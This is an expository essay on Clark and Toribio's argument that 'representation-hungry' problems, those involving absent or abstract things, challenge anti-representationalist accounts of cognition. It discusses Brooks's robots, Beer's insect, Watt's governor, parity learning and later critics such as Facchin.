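# Clark and Toribio's "Doing Without Representing?" and representation-hungry problems

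## The case against internal representations in the early 1990s

*Doing without representing?* (1994), a paper in the philosophy of cognitive science by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, examines whether scientists can explain intelligent behaviour without internal representations, which are inner states that stand in for things in the world and guide behaviour. Several roboticists and modellers had recently argued that they could, citing working systems as evidence. Clark and Toribio took the challenge seriously but thought these systems were a poor test because none had to deal with a "representation-hungry" problem, such as one about something absent or imaginary.

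### What counts as an internal representation

A dispute about whether minds contain representations needs an agreed sense of the word, and both sides in this one borrowed theirs from the philosopher John Haugeland. In a 1991 essay Haugeland considered systems that must adjust their behaviour to features of their surroundings. On his account such a system uses representations when three conditions hold:

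1. The features that matter are not always reliably present to the system, so it cannot count on a signal from them when it has to act.
2. Something else stands in for the missing feature and guides behaviour in its place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a wider scheme, in which related states systematically stand in for a range of other things.

Some plants turn their leaves to follow the sun. They do not represent the sun's position, because the sunlight controls the leaves the whole time and nothing needs to stand in for it. Gastric juices are a harder case. A stomach that starts secreting before a meal arrives is adjusting to food that is not there yet, so one might say that the juices stand in for the food. Haugeland still excludes them because they do not belong to a family of secretions that stand in for other states of affairs.

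A representation can meet these conditions without looking like a sentence. William Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) separates the question of whether a representation stands in for something from the question of what format it has. Until the early 1990s, the main disputes in cognitive science were mostly about format. Classicists such as Jerry Fodor, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the mind works much like a computer program, operating on explicit representations, which are symbols that a process can copy, move and combine like words in a sentence. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that only this combinatorial structure could explain why people can think an unlimited number of systematically related thoughts.

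Connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like units, and they looked for representations in the strengths of the connections and in the patterns of activity across the units. In 1991, for example, Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases" it predicted a plural verb, although the nearest noun was singular. Elman analysed the activity of the network's 70 internal units statistically and found that grammatical differences between sentences showed up as differences in the overall pattern. No single unit stood for "plural subject", but Elman still took the pattern to represent something, as did nearly every other connectionist. Classicists and connectionists disagreed about what representations are like, but both assumed that they exist.

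Anti-representationalists questioned the need for internal representations, which both camps had taken for granted. They relied less on philosophical argument than on three systems that appeared to do well without them.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was reacting to the practice of building robots that sense their surroundings, assemble a model of them, plan using the model, and then act. The standard success story was Shakey, a mobile robot that researchers at SRI in California developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A separate computer analysed the images from Shakey's camera and merged the results into a description of the world in formal logic. A planning program then used that description to work out a sequence of actions. Brooks thought this had worked only because the engineers had prepared the rooms carefully. The walls were a uniform colour with dark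 baseboards, the lighting was good, and the only obstacles were large blocks and wedges with each face painted a different colour. He pointed out that twenty years later, no mobile robot had managed to do in an ordinary office everything Shakey did in its prepared rooms.

Brooks's robot Allen had a ring of 12 sonars, which measured the distance to the nearest object in 12 directions about once a second. Brooks built its control system in three layers, each a small network of simple machines that passed messages to one another.

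Allen's bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, the robot turns away from the obstacles and drives off. Another module in the same layer halts the robot when something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen sits still in the middle of an empty room and retreats when a person walks up to it.

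The wander layer generates a random heading about every ten seconds. It treats the heading as an attractive force, combines it with the repulsive forces from the sonars, and sends the result down in place of the avoid layer's own command. The robot then wanders around the room without hitting things. The explore layer, which sits above the wander layer, selects a distant open area and steers towards it. Meanwhile, it blocks the random headings, tracks how far obstacles have pushed the robot off course, and corrects for this.

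Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. A higher layer takes control by briefly replacing some of the messages travelling through the layer below. The lower layer never stops running, so if exploration fails the robot still avoids collisions. The layers have no central map of the room to consult. Brooks answered the objection that the sonar readings are themselves a kind of representation by saying that, at most, one process passes a number to another, and no component needs to treat the number as a symbol for anything.

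Brooks's slogan, from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), was that "the world is its own best model". A stored description goes out of date and leaves things out, whereas a robot that senses its surroundings often enough can check them directly. Brooks also had some evidence from outside his own laboratory. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA funded a vehicle meant to drive itself along a road. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, but the models were badly wrong. Two teams then succeeded without such a model, using programs that found the road in the camera image and steered to keep the vehicle on it.

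Brooks's position was less extreme than it can seem. A historical review of his best-known paper, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him complaining that critics took him to forbid representation altogether. He said he rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but was content for a robot to have partial models of the world.

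### Beer's walking insect

Allen showed that a robot could get around without a central model. But it did not provide a general way to explain such behaviour, and a sceptic could suspect that any full explanation would still need representations. Randall Beer, a computer scientist who built artificial insects, offered dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time, as an alternative.

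In 1992 Beer and John Gallagher simulated an insect with six legs. A network of five neuron-like units drove each leg. Three of the units controlled movement (foot up or down, swing forward, swing back), the other two connected only to units in the network, and a sensor supplied the leg's current angle. Beer and Gallagher set the connection strengths with a genetic algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm started from random candidates, scored each by how far forward the insect moved in a fixed time, and repeatedly copied, mixed and mutated the better ones. Successful controllers produced the tripod gait of real insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

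Nobody had designed these networks, so there was no blueprint showing what each unit was for. Beer explained them geometrically. Each unit's activity has its own axis, and the five axes together define a state space, which contains every state the network could be in. At any moment the network is at one point in that space, and as its state changes, the point traces a path called a trajectory. An attractor is a point or region towards which nearby trajectories converge, much as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Attractors depend on quantities outside the network, such as the signal from the angle sensor. An attractor can shift as that signal changes. It can also suddenly vanish and another appear elsewhere, which mathematicians call a bifurcation.

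A single leg starts in front of the body with its foot on the ground. Given the sensor's signal at this angle, the network has an attractor, or resting point, in the part of state space where the foot stays down and the leg pushes backwards. This stance phase carries the body forward, but it also changes the angle of the leg, which changes the signal. Past a certain angle, the stance attractor disappears and the network moves towards a new one, where the foot is up and the leg swings forward. The swing brings the leg back to the front and the signal back to its earlier value, so the stance attractor reappears and the next step begins.

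So the rhythm of walking can come from the coupling of network and body, in which each continuously influences the other, and need not be stored in the network. Some of the controllers that had evolved with a working angle sensor walked badly or not at all without one. Others, which had evolved with a sensor that was only sometimes available, could walk with or without it. Beer explains why the leg alternates between stance and swing, and what would happen if something knocked it off its path, without mentioning an inner state that stands for the leg's position.

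### Watt's governor and what the arm angle does

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who had earlier written about connectionist representations, made the most explicit argument. His paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" came out in 1995, but Clark and Toribio had already listed it as forthcoming. Its central example is James Watt's eighteenth-century governor for steam engines.

A steam engine that drives machinery has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed, even though the steam pressure and the workload keep changing. Somebody or something has to adjust the throttle valve. Van Gelder first imagined how a modern programmer might do it:

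1. Measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed.
2. If they match, go back and measure again.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the valve adjustment that would change it by that amount.
4. Adjust the valve and start over.

This device would depend on representations throughout. It would need one number for the speed and another for the pressure, and it would calculate with those numbers one step at a time.

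James Watt's solution has none of these steps. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from it. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve, so less steam comes through and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens, and the engine speeds up.

The mathematics is the same sort that Beer used. Van Gelder described the motion of the arms with the equation

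d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n a constant for the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them back down, and the third damps the motion so that they settle. Hold the engine speed fixed and set the velocity and acceleration of the arms to zero, and the equation reduces, for arms that have lifted off the vertical, to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Each speed high enough to lift the arms therefore has its own resting angle, and that angle is an attractor. In the working engine the speed does not stay fixed, of course, because the arms control the valve and the valve affects the speed. A second equation describes that dependence, and the two together describe a coupled system.

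The obvious objection is that the arm angle represents the engine speed. Van Gelder called this idea misleading and gave four reasons, all of which Bechtel later disputed.

Van Gelder first argued that if the angle of the arms were a representation, describing it as one should help explain the governor, yet standard accounts never use the word. Bechtel replied that the test is whether the explanation relies on one thing standing in for another, not whether it uses the word, and he thought it plainly does. The speed of the flywheel cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that the valve linkage could use. In Bechtel's view, anyone who fails to see this has not understood the machine.

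Van Gelder also argued that the angle of the governor's arms may correlate with the engine's speed, but correlation alone does not make one thing represent another. Bechtel agreed, and his account also requires a user, meaning a process that relies on the state because of the information it carries. In the governor, the valve mechanism fills that role.

Van Gelder also denied that the arms properly correlate with the engine's speed. Except when the engine is running steadily, the arms lag behind its speed, and they move the valve while they lag. This seems the weakest of his reasons. As Bechtel pointed out, a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, an alarm for radiation leaks represents a leak every time it goes off, even if every alarm is false.

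Van Gelder thought the deepest reason was that angle and speed each determine the other at every moment. He considered "standing for", a one-way relation, too simple to describe this. Bechtel argued that a state can stand in for something while being coupled to it, and can help produce a response that changes that thing.

Bechtel has the stronger arguments in most of these exchanges but, as he acknowledged, his notion of representation is so undemanding that it applies to almost any system that evolution or an engineer has fitted to its surroundings. It even covers fermentation, where the presence of a certain molecule signals that the cell needs more energy. Haugeland's conditions are stricter. The engine's speed acts on the governor's arms all the time, much as sunlight acts on the plant's leaves, so by his test the governor looks like a poor candidate for having representations. Much of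 the disagreement is therefore about what should count as a representation. Bechtel also suspected that van Gelder and his allies really disliked the language-like format of classical symbols.

Van Gelder offered the steam governor as a "landmark for models of cognition", a better prototype than the digital computer for whatever brains do, though he never claimed that it thinks. Brooks proposed that representation is the wrong unit for building the bulk of an intelligent system. Clark and Toribio examined the general claim that internal representation is not essential to cognition, and that researchers who assume otherwise are carrying over a habit from computing.

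In a 1995 passage that Bechtel quotes, even van Gelder, writing with Robert Port, allowed that dynamical models have "plenty of room for representation", and that states, attractors and whole trajectories might all have representational status. But van Gelder and Port insisted that a classical program has rules for transforming representations, whereas the equations of a dynamical model govern numerical quantities, whether or not any of those quantities represents something.

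## What makes a problem representation-hungry

Clark and Toribio objected to drawing a conclusion about cognition in general from Allen, Beer's insect and Watt's governor, though they did not dispute that these systems work without a central model or a stock of symbols. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin (2026), who himself rejects internal representations, describes their objection as a charge that anti-representationalists are being premature, because they have yet to explain how anyone thinks about absent or abstract things without representations.

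### Where the case against representations falls short

Clark and Toribio replied in part that the critics' evidence counts only against explicit representations. Brooks and van Gelder had both contrasted their examples with machines that work on stored symbols. A robot or an engine that manages without such symbols may still have representations in another format, such as the patterns of activity that Elman found in his network. The dispute was about inner states that scientists postulate to explain behaviour, not the beliefs and mental images that people notice in themselves. A person might be entirely unaware of the postulated states, and, as Facchin points out, Clark and Toribio never appeal to introspection.

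Beer had set a stricter standard, that a symbol must represent something *to* the agent. This is understandable, because an outside observer can match almost any state of almost any system with something in the world, and that alone should not make the state a representation. But Clark and Toribio found the "to" obscure. It would make sense if the agent contained a reader who consulted the symbols and understood them. Nobody in the debate believed in such a reader, whose own understanding would then need explaining. Without one, the standard seems to require only that the state affect what the agent does in a way that suits what it stands for. A pattern of activity in a neural network can meet that requirement as well as a symbol in a program can.

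The strongest reply is that each showcase system receives a usable signal from the thing it has to deal with. Obstacles return Allen's sonar pulses, a sensor supplies the angle of the insect's leg, and the governor's spindle turns with the flywheel. Clark and Toribio wrote that the tasks are all ones where suitable stimuli exist and "can be pressed into service in place of internal representations". Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks where no such stimulus exists.

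Clark and Toribio said this held "without exception", which is slightly too strong, because some of Beer's controllers could walk with no angle sensor. But this exception does little to support the general conclusion, because an insect can keep up a walking rhythm without information about anything absent.

### Absent things and unruly signs

Clark and Toribio call a problem representation-hungry if it meets one or both of these conditions:

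1. The agent has to reason about a state of affairs that is absent, does not exist, or is counterfactual, meaning that it would hold only if things were different.
2. The agent has to respond selectively to features whose physical signs in the surroundings are "complex and unruly", for example because they form an open-ended list of alternatives.

Clark and Toribio's example of an absent state of affairs comes from macaques. The support of a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and these females tend to support the monkeys that groom them. It is therefore wise to avoid fighting a monkey seen grooming such a female, and macaques often do so, even long after the grooming has stopped. When a macaque backs down, it can receive no signal from the grooming, which is over, or from the female's intervention, which has not happened and may never happen. Clark and Toribio concluded that a good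 explanation will, on the face of it, have to mention some representation of rank and some memory of who groomed whom.

This can apply even while the monkey is responding to its surroundings. It watches its rival and moves away, much as Allen moves away from a wall, but it cannot sense its reason for doing so. Facchin gives the human example of buying coffee beans for tomorrow morning. The shopper sees the shelves and steers around other people, but the purpose of the trip is a cup of coffee that does not exist yet.

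Clark and Toribio illustrated unruly signs with the task of picking out the valuable things in a room, or the things that belong to the Pope. The Pope's ring, robes, mitre and staff are all visible, but they share no colour, shape or texture that a sensor could detect. The list is also open-ended, since the Pope could acquire something new, such as a bicycle. Recognising the same person by face and by voice poses a similar problem, as does finding a useful signal among many irrelevant ones.

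Philosophers often shorten the two conditions to "absent" and "abstract", but "abstract" can mislead because here it describes things with unruly physical signs. Numbers are abstract in the ordinary sense, but they fall under "absent" because they have no location and give off no signal. As Facchin reads the definition, someone who solves x² = 9 is dealing with an absent target, the number 3. The Pope's ring is a solid piece of metal, but it counts as abstract when the task is to recognise it as the Pope's.

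### Compression and dilation

The definition covers problems as different as algebra and grocery shopping, but Clark and Toribio thought that both conditions call for the same basic ability, regrouping sensory inputs. Sometimes a system has to compress its inputs, treating them as alike although they affect its sensors very differently, as the Pope's ring and robes do. At other times it has to dilate them, treating them as different although they affect its sensors in nearly the same way, as the Pope's ring and a good replica would. The macaques' problem also requires dilation, in a sense, because the rival looks much the same as it did before it groomed the female, yet the sensible response to it has changed.

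As an illustration, take a device with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It must output 1 exactly when the inputs differ.

| First input | Second input | Recoded pair | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | different | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | different | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | same | 0 |

If the device has only the first input, and it is 1, two rows of the table remain, one with output 0 and one with output 1, so the odds are still 50%. The second input alone is equally uninformative. Once the device recodes the pair as "same" or "different", the answer follows immediately. The recoding compresses by grouping (0, 1) with (1, 0), although they differ in both positions, and dilates by separating (0, 0) from (0, 1), although they agree in the first.

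Clark was studying the general form of this difficulty with Chris Thornton, a colleague at the University of Sussex. Their paper *Trading spaces* (1997) distinguishes two types of learning problem. In a type-1 problem, the pattern the learner needs is visible in the data as given. In a type-2 problem, it becomes visible only after the learner systematically recodes the data.

An earlier version of *Trading Spaces* (Clark and Thornton, 1993) has a small example with six training cases. Each case has two numbers as inputs and a 0 or 1 as output, and the hidden rule is that the output is 1 when the two numbers are exactly one apart. Knowing only the first number leaves the probability of a 1 at 50%, and knowing only the second shifts it only to 33% or 67%. If the learner replaces each pair of numbers with the difference between them, the probability becomes 0% or 100% in every case.

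Their main example is parity, which extends the same-or-different problem to longer strings of digits. The correct output is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s. Clark and Thornton describe a network trained on 12 of the 16 possible strings by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. The network typically learns those 12 quickly and well but usually fails on the other four. (They call this 3-bit parity, but 16 strings means four bits.)

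This happens because changing any one digit of a string reverses the answer, so the strings most similar to a given string all have the opposite output. A network that classifies a new string by its similarity to those it was trained on will tend to get it wrong. A large enough network will almost certainly learn all 16 answers if it is trained on all 16 strings, so storing the answers is not the difficulty.

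A learner cannot try out recodings until one works, because there are infinitely many of them. Clark and Thornton argue that animals and people still solve type-2 problems all the time. Even a robot that should approach small objects and avoid large ones would face such a problem. A small box nearby can fill as much of its view as a large box far away, so it has to relate apparent size to distance. Clark and Thornton argue that learners solve such problems by starting with simpler ones and reusing the results. Each solution supplies recoded inputs for the next problem, which reduces the search needed to solve it. They suggest that language and culture extend the same strategy.

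Networks have become much better at parity since then. In *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, Ma (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on 963 of the 2,048 possible strings of 11 binary digits. In the 24 runs that Ma analysed, the network generalised to strings outside its training set. So the failure in the 1990s did not reveal a fixed limit on what networks can learn from examples.

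But Ma's training data contained the intermediate results. The network had to give the running parity after each digit as well as the parity of the whole string, and each answer follows from the previous one and the new digit by the same-or-different rule. Clark and Thornton would expect this kind of help to make the problem manageable.

Parity also remains a standard example of a target that is hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree of small units that computes it exactly. Each unit at the bottom takes two digits and outputs whether they differ, and the units above do the same with the results. A string of 16 digits needs only 15 units. But the same paper includes a theorem that gradient descent, the general method to which backpropagation belongs, cannot learn the whole class of parity functions in a number of steps that grows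 only polynomially with the length of the string. So a system can implement the right recoding with few units even when finding that recoding is extremely hard.

### A continuum of representations

Both results are about learning, while Clark and Toribio's argument is about what a system must contain once it can do the task. Clark and Thornton agreed with them on this point, and thought it "virtually impossible" to describe the product of each recoding without talk of internal representations. Clark and Toribio called such a product a modest representation, meaning an inner state that regroups sensory inputs so that the system can respond to a property its sensors do not detect directly. It does not have to be an explicit symbol.

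Modest representations lie partway along a continuum. One end includes devices like a bump sensor, a switch that makes a robot reverse when it hits a wall. The collision drives the response directly, so nothing needs to stand in for the wall. The governor seems to belong near this end too. Its arms turn speed into an angle, but they do not regroup anything, because a given speed always pulls them towards the same angle.

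A unit that becomes active whenever two inputs differ, whatever the inputs are, is a modest representation. Networks such as Elman's, whose hidden layers (the units between input and output) systematically encode many things, are further along the continuum. The far end consists of inner states that can be active with no stimulus present, as when someone in Rome plans a walk through London. These are the clearest stand-ins, because nothing in the person's surroundings could guide the planning instead.

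Clark and Toribio credited the anti-representationalists with drawing attention to this range, which a simple choice between "representational" and "non-representational" hides. But the continuum fits awkwardly with the definition they borrowed from Haugeland. A lone same-or-different unit belongs to no wider scheme of related states, so by Haugeland's third condition it is not a representation. (Facchin separately objects that this condition is circular, because it defines representations by their place in a "representational scheme".) Clark and Toribio could reply that this is why they call such states modest. But the more modest the state, the less an anti-representationalist concedes by admitting that it exists.

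The continuum also weakens the contrast between dynamical and representational explanations. Elman's network is a dynamical system too, and each new word moves it to another point in its state space. A description of these movements that didn't mention grammar would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why sentences made of quite different words move the network to neighbouring regions. They do so because they share a grammatical structure. Saying that a region stands for that structure supplies the explanation and is compatible with the dynamical description. So a dynamical model can be evidence against explicit symbols while leaving open whether the system has internal representations.

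### How strong the conclusion is

Clark and Toribio argue that the robots and the governor do not provide a "representation-free" explanation of object recognition, counterfactual reasoning or responses to abstract features. They do not think it "simply inconceivable" that these could all turn out to have one. Facchin accepts this caveat and treats the argument as an empirical challenge, although some later critics read it as a claim that representations are necessary.

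Elsewhere in the paper Clark and Toribio sound more confident. They write that a system that can pick out the Pope's belongings must group very different inputs together, then base its further processing on an inner item whose content corresponds to the abstract property the inputs share. Any such item, they say, will "surely" count as an internal representation. But if the problem requires such an item, and any such item is a representation, then a representation-free solution is impossible by definition, and it is hard to see what the conceivable alternative could be.

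The two statements are compatible only if a system can sometimes solve the problem without anything in that role. For small problems it clearly can. A list of four entries gives the correct output for every pair of binary inputs, and nothing in the list stands for "different". The network that learned 12 strings and failed on the other four may have worked in a similar way. A list of the Pope's belongings would also fail on anything new he acquired until someone added it. The case for an inner representation therefore depends on whether the system can handle new instances, which experimenters can test.

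They cannot test whether "surely" is justified. Suppose an engineer built a robot that reliably picked out valuable objects of kinds it had never encountered, and explained its behaviour entirely in terms of attractors and coupling. Clark and Toribio would look for the inner state that all the valuable objects produce and call it a modest representation. An anti-representationalist could accept every equation, agree that the state exists, and still refuse to call it a representation.

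## Whether absent and abstract things require representations

Whether that refusal is reasonable depends partly on whether absence and abstractness are themselves reasons to posit representations. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin argue that they are not. A theorist who already explains simple perception and action without representations, they say, need not posit them just because the object is absent or its physical signs are irregular. They leave open whether scientists have other good reasons.

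They target the claim that such cases *necessitate* representations, which is stronger than Clark and Toribio's most careful version. But the criticism also matters for the weaker claim, because if absence and abstractness make no difference, Clark and Toribio have no grounds for calling Allen and the governor a poor test.

### A sideboard that is no longer there

Degenaar and Myin describe someone who has to walk around a sideboard to cross her hallway. One day the sideboard is gone, but she still takes the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off or she is distracted. The process that guides her may be the same as before. If so, removing the sideboard cannot have changed whether that process involves a representation.

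That much seems right, but Clark and Toribio had a slightly different kind of case in mind. On Haugeland's account, a system needs a stand-in when it must adjust to something it cannot count on sensing. Once the sideboard is gone, there is nothing to adjust to, and the curve is just a habit that no longer serves a purpose.

A better test would leave the sideboard in place and turn off the lights. The woman then avoids a sideboard she cannot see, so something in her has to make up for the missing signal. If she can do this only along her usual path, a fixed sequence of movements might explain it. If she can also avoid it after coming in through a different door, or put her keys down on top of it, one inner resource is guiding several actions suited to the same location. That is much closer to what Haugeland meant by a stand-in within a wider scheme.

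Degenaar and Myin expect the objection that their example is contrived, so they turn to visual imagery, where the object is normally absent. Many researchers think imagining something is continuous with seeing it. The two involve many of the same brain areas. People who imagine an object make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image.

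Seeing and imagining could be continuous in this way if both involve representations or if neither does. On one theory that does not use representations, seeing a red patch consists in exploring it with eye and head movements that produce characteristic changes in stimulation. Imagining the patch would then be a partial, mostly hidden version of the same activity. Degenaar and Myin conclude that whether imagery is representational depends on one's theory of perception, not on the object's absence.

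But this theory explains seeing as a two-way interaction, and imagery has only one side of it. When someone looks at a real patch, each eye movement changes the stimulation, which helps to guide the next movement. An imagined patch provides no such feedback. Degenaar and Myin use this difference to explain how people can tell imagining from seeing, since images do not change systematically as the body moves and do not grab attention as a flash of light does. They do not explain, however, what guides the routine without this feedback, so that someone who imagines her kitchen goes through the routine for her kitchen and not for some other room. They could say that she has kept a skill, but a skill that guides the routine in place of the room, and that works for countless other rooms too, looks very much like a stand-in by Haugeland's conditions.

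### Many causes, one effect

Clark and Toribio's argument about unruly signs relies on an inner state that many different inputs produce. Degenaar and Myin reply that this happens everywhere. A hand, a puff of air or a magnet can move a small piece of iron, but the movement does not represent any of them. Facchin reports the philosopher William Ramsey's example of the rate at which a car's spark plugs fire. The rate responds to a mix of pedal and cruise control positions, and Ramsey sees no need to call it a representation.

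The iron example is easily answered, because Clark and Toribio required further processing that operates on the inner state, and nothing uses the iron's movement. Degenaar and Myin accept in a footnote that a state's wider role might make it a representation, but they count this as a different argument that does not rest on abstractness. Clark and Toribio could fairly reply that the wider role was always part of their argument.

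The spark plugs are harder to exclude, because the rest of the engine does depend on their firing. Haugeland's third condition may not exclude them, since different rates could form a family of related states. His first condition looks more promising, because the controls are always connected to the engine, so it never has to act without a signal from them. However, the Pope's ring may also be in full view the whole time, so if a continuous signal is enough to rule out representation, Clark and Toribio's own example might be ruled out too.

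They would have to say that light from the ring is reliably present but a signal of *belonging to the Pope* is not. This is plausible, but one could equally say that the engine receives no single signal of how fast the driver wants to go. The clearest difference is that the engine has a fixed set of inputs. A new kind of pedal does nothing until a mechanic connects it, whereas a person who knows what belongs to the Pope can respond correctly to the new bicycle. So Haugeland's conditions answer Ramsey only when combined with the requirement that the system handle new instances.

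Degenaar and Myin also consider a defender who stipulates that any capacity for dealing with absent or abstract things is representational, and so is any inner state that contributes to it. They object that no finding in neuroscience could then count against representations, and that the inner states would count as representational only because of the capacity they were supposed to explain. The philosopher Farid Zahnoun similarly objects that the argument confuses what is to be explained with what explains it. A thought about Paris is about something, but it doesn't follow that the inner states that produce the thought are also about something. This warning is fair for imagination and reasoning, which people ordinarily describe in representational terms. It has less force against the macaque example, because "avoids fighting this rival" describes only behaviour.

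### Judging an imagined reach

These criticisms leave open the possibility of explaining representation-hungry cases without representations, but they do not supply the explanations. Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager made one of the few attempts with an experiment and an explicit model. In *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction* (2000), they took up Clark's challenge to explain thoughts about the outcome of imagined actions. They later published the work in a journal as *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002).

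Fourteen participants each stood facing a small cylinder on a table, 75 cm beyond the furthest point they could reach by bending forward with an outstretched arm. The experimenter handed them one wooden rod at a time, and they said whether they could reach the cylinder with it from where they stood. They never tried to reach it, and nobody told them whether they were right. The rods ranged from 57 to 91.5 cm in steps of 1.5 cm, too small to notice from one rod to the next. In some sequences the rods got steadily longer, in some they got shorter, and in others the order was random. Each participant made 480 judgements.

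The model treats the answers "yes" and "no" as two attractors, which correspond to the low points of the curve

V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴

where x is the judgement and k sets how far the curve tilts. When k is below about −0.38 the curve has a single valley, "no", and when k is above about 0.38 the only valley is "yes". In between it has both, and a system already in one valley tends to stay there. On its own, this predicts that people will stick with "no" for a while as the rods get longer, and stick with "yes" for a while as they get shorter.

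Van Rooij and colleagues then added a second equation:

k = λ + (N_no − N_yes)S

Here λ is proportional to the length of the rod, N_no and N_yes grow as the participant repeats each answer, and S covers characteristics of the participant, which may vary during the session. A long run of "no" answers raises k and makes "yes" come sooner. This opposes the tendency to stick with an answer, and which effect is stronger depends on S and the number of repetitions.

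Two participants overestimated their reach so much that they never switched answers properly, and the analysis covered the other twelve. On average they switched at 66.9 cm when the rods were getting longer and at 70.7 cm when they were getting shorter, although they needed a rod of about 75 cm. When a rising sequence was paired with a falling one, people switched early in 66 pairs, stuck with their answer in 20, and switched at the same length both ways in only six. In random sequences they tended to repeat their previous answer. The model also correctly predicted that early switching would be more common when the rising sequence came first, because participants who overestimate their reach then build up a longer run of "yes".

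The experiment shows that these judgements depend on their own recent history, which we would not expect if people were consulting a fixed inner model. But the most common pattern, early switching, is the opposite of what two attractors alone would produce. It comes from the added term. Because van Rooij and colleagues could not measure S, they tested only the direction of the effects, not their size.

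A more serious gap is that the model takes rod length as a given number. The equations do not explain how a participant relates the rod to the distance of the table and the length of their own arm, which is the part of the task that seemed to need a representation of the imagined reach. The two-attractor equation was first used to model how listeners sort speech sounds into categories, which suggests that it describes how people switch between two answers, whatever the question. A representationalist can accept it as an account of switching and still hold that an inner model supplies λ. The task is also only mildly representation-hungry, since the participant can see the cylinder and feel the rod.

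### Planning and imagining as skilled activity

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, cover a wider range of cases. They rely on the concept of an affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a creature with the right skills, as a chair affords sitting to a person. Human surroundings are full of affordances that depend on social practices, such as timetables, offices and dinner at a certain hour. People learn to respond to many of these at once, over periods ranging from seconds to hours.

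Kiverstein and Rietveld's example of planning is someone who has to catch the 17.30 train home to have dinner with the family. The train is absent all afternoon, but the traveller responds to something present at each step, when looking at a watch, leaving the office in time, locking the door and taking the usual route to the station. The longer activity of getting home constrains these shorter ones. Kiverstein and Rietveld see no point at which the traveller must withdraw from the surroundings to reason about a stand-in for the train.

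This works best for a familiar routine. Suppose the train is cancelled and the traveller has to choose between a bus and a lift from a colleague, neither of which has arrived. Kiverstein and Rietveld would say that people adjust their readiness to act as events unfold, but this does not explain how the traveller compares two journeys that have not happened. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, thinks that planning over time is a representation-hungry problem in its own right. He argues that even if anti-representationalists could explain cognition about absent and abstract things, it would still be very hard to see how they could explain planning.

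To explain imagination, Kiverstein and Rietveld discuss a case from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who pictures the house in New Jersey where he grew up in the 1970s, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. They suggest that he is pretending to do what he would do if he were perceiving the room, and that he re-enacts the states of readiness with which he once responded to its affordances, without making the movements. Since they think perception involves no representations, they hold that re-enacting it involves none either.

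They consider the objection that pretending to deal with absent things requires an inner model of them. Rotating a wooden block in imagination, for instance, would seem to require a model of the block. They answer that a model carries information because its states vary systematically with what it models, and that a person's readiness to act can vary in the same way with the affordances around them, without a model in the head.

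This explains perception better than memory. The bedroom may no longer exist, so whatever makes Shapiro imagine a Hendrix poster rather than some other picture must have stayed with him. Kiverstein and Rietveld's own account of representation makes the difficulty worse. They say a state that stands in for something can be inaccurate, as when someone remembers green walls as blue, and they allow that a re-enactment can fail to match the original experience. If a re-enactment can be inaccurate about a room that isn't there, it has the feature they used to identify representations.

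Kiverstein and Rietveld say much less about abstract thought. On their account, children learn from adults' speech which unruly similarities matter, and this training eventually allows them to carry on the practice alone. That may well be how people learn what counts as the Pope's property, but it does not explain what in a trained person makes it possible to recognise a new item. Kiverstein and Rietveld do not claim to have dealt with every dimension of the challenge. They describe their paper as an alternative framework and leave a fuller treatment of abstract thought and creative imagination to later work.

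### Information in the surroundings

In a 2025 paper, Matej Kohár tried to meet the challenge with non-representational mechanisms. Facchin lists this among several attempts that have so far failed to convince representationalists. He himself aims to show that anti-representationalists never needed to meet the challenge. He argues that it tacitly assumes that when a target is absent or abstract, the surroundings generally do not provide the information needed to deal with it. Without this premise, it does not follow from the target's sending no usable signal that the information must be inside the agent.

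In Facchin's main counterexample, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 km from Milan, and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city, so she has no mental map of it. She still gets there by train and underground, using signs, maps, her phone and perhaps directions from a passer-by. The cathedral is absent for nearly the whole journey, but information about how to reach it is available at every stage.

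Facchin adds many similar cases. Expert bartenders line up different glasses in the order they have to make the drinks. Several species of wasp mark places they have already searched with a chemical, and robots with no memory store have learned to solve mazes using their position relative to the walls. Clark himself often stressed how much external props can do. Facchin even questions the macaque example, because closely affiliated monkeys tend to stay near each other and monkeys often display rank in obvious ways. A macaque might therefore learn to associate a rival with a powerful female without storing any grooming event. Observers could test this by checking whether the macaque still backs down when the female is out of sight.

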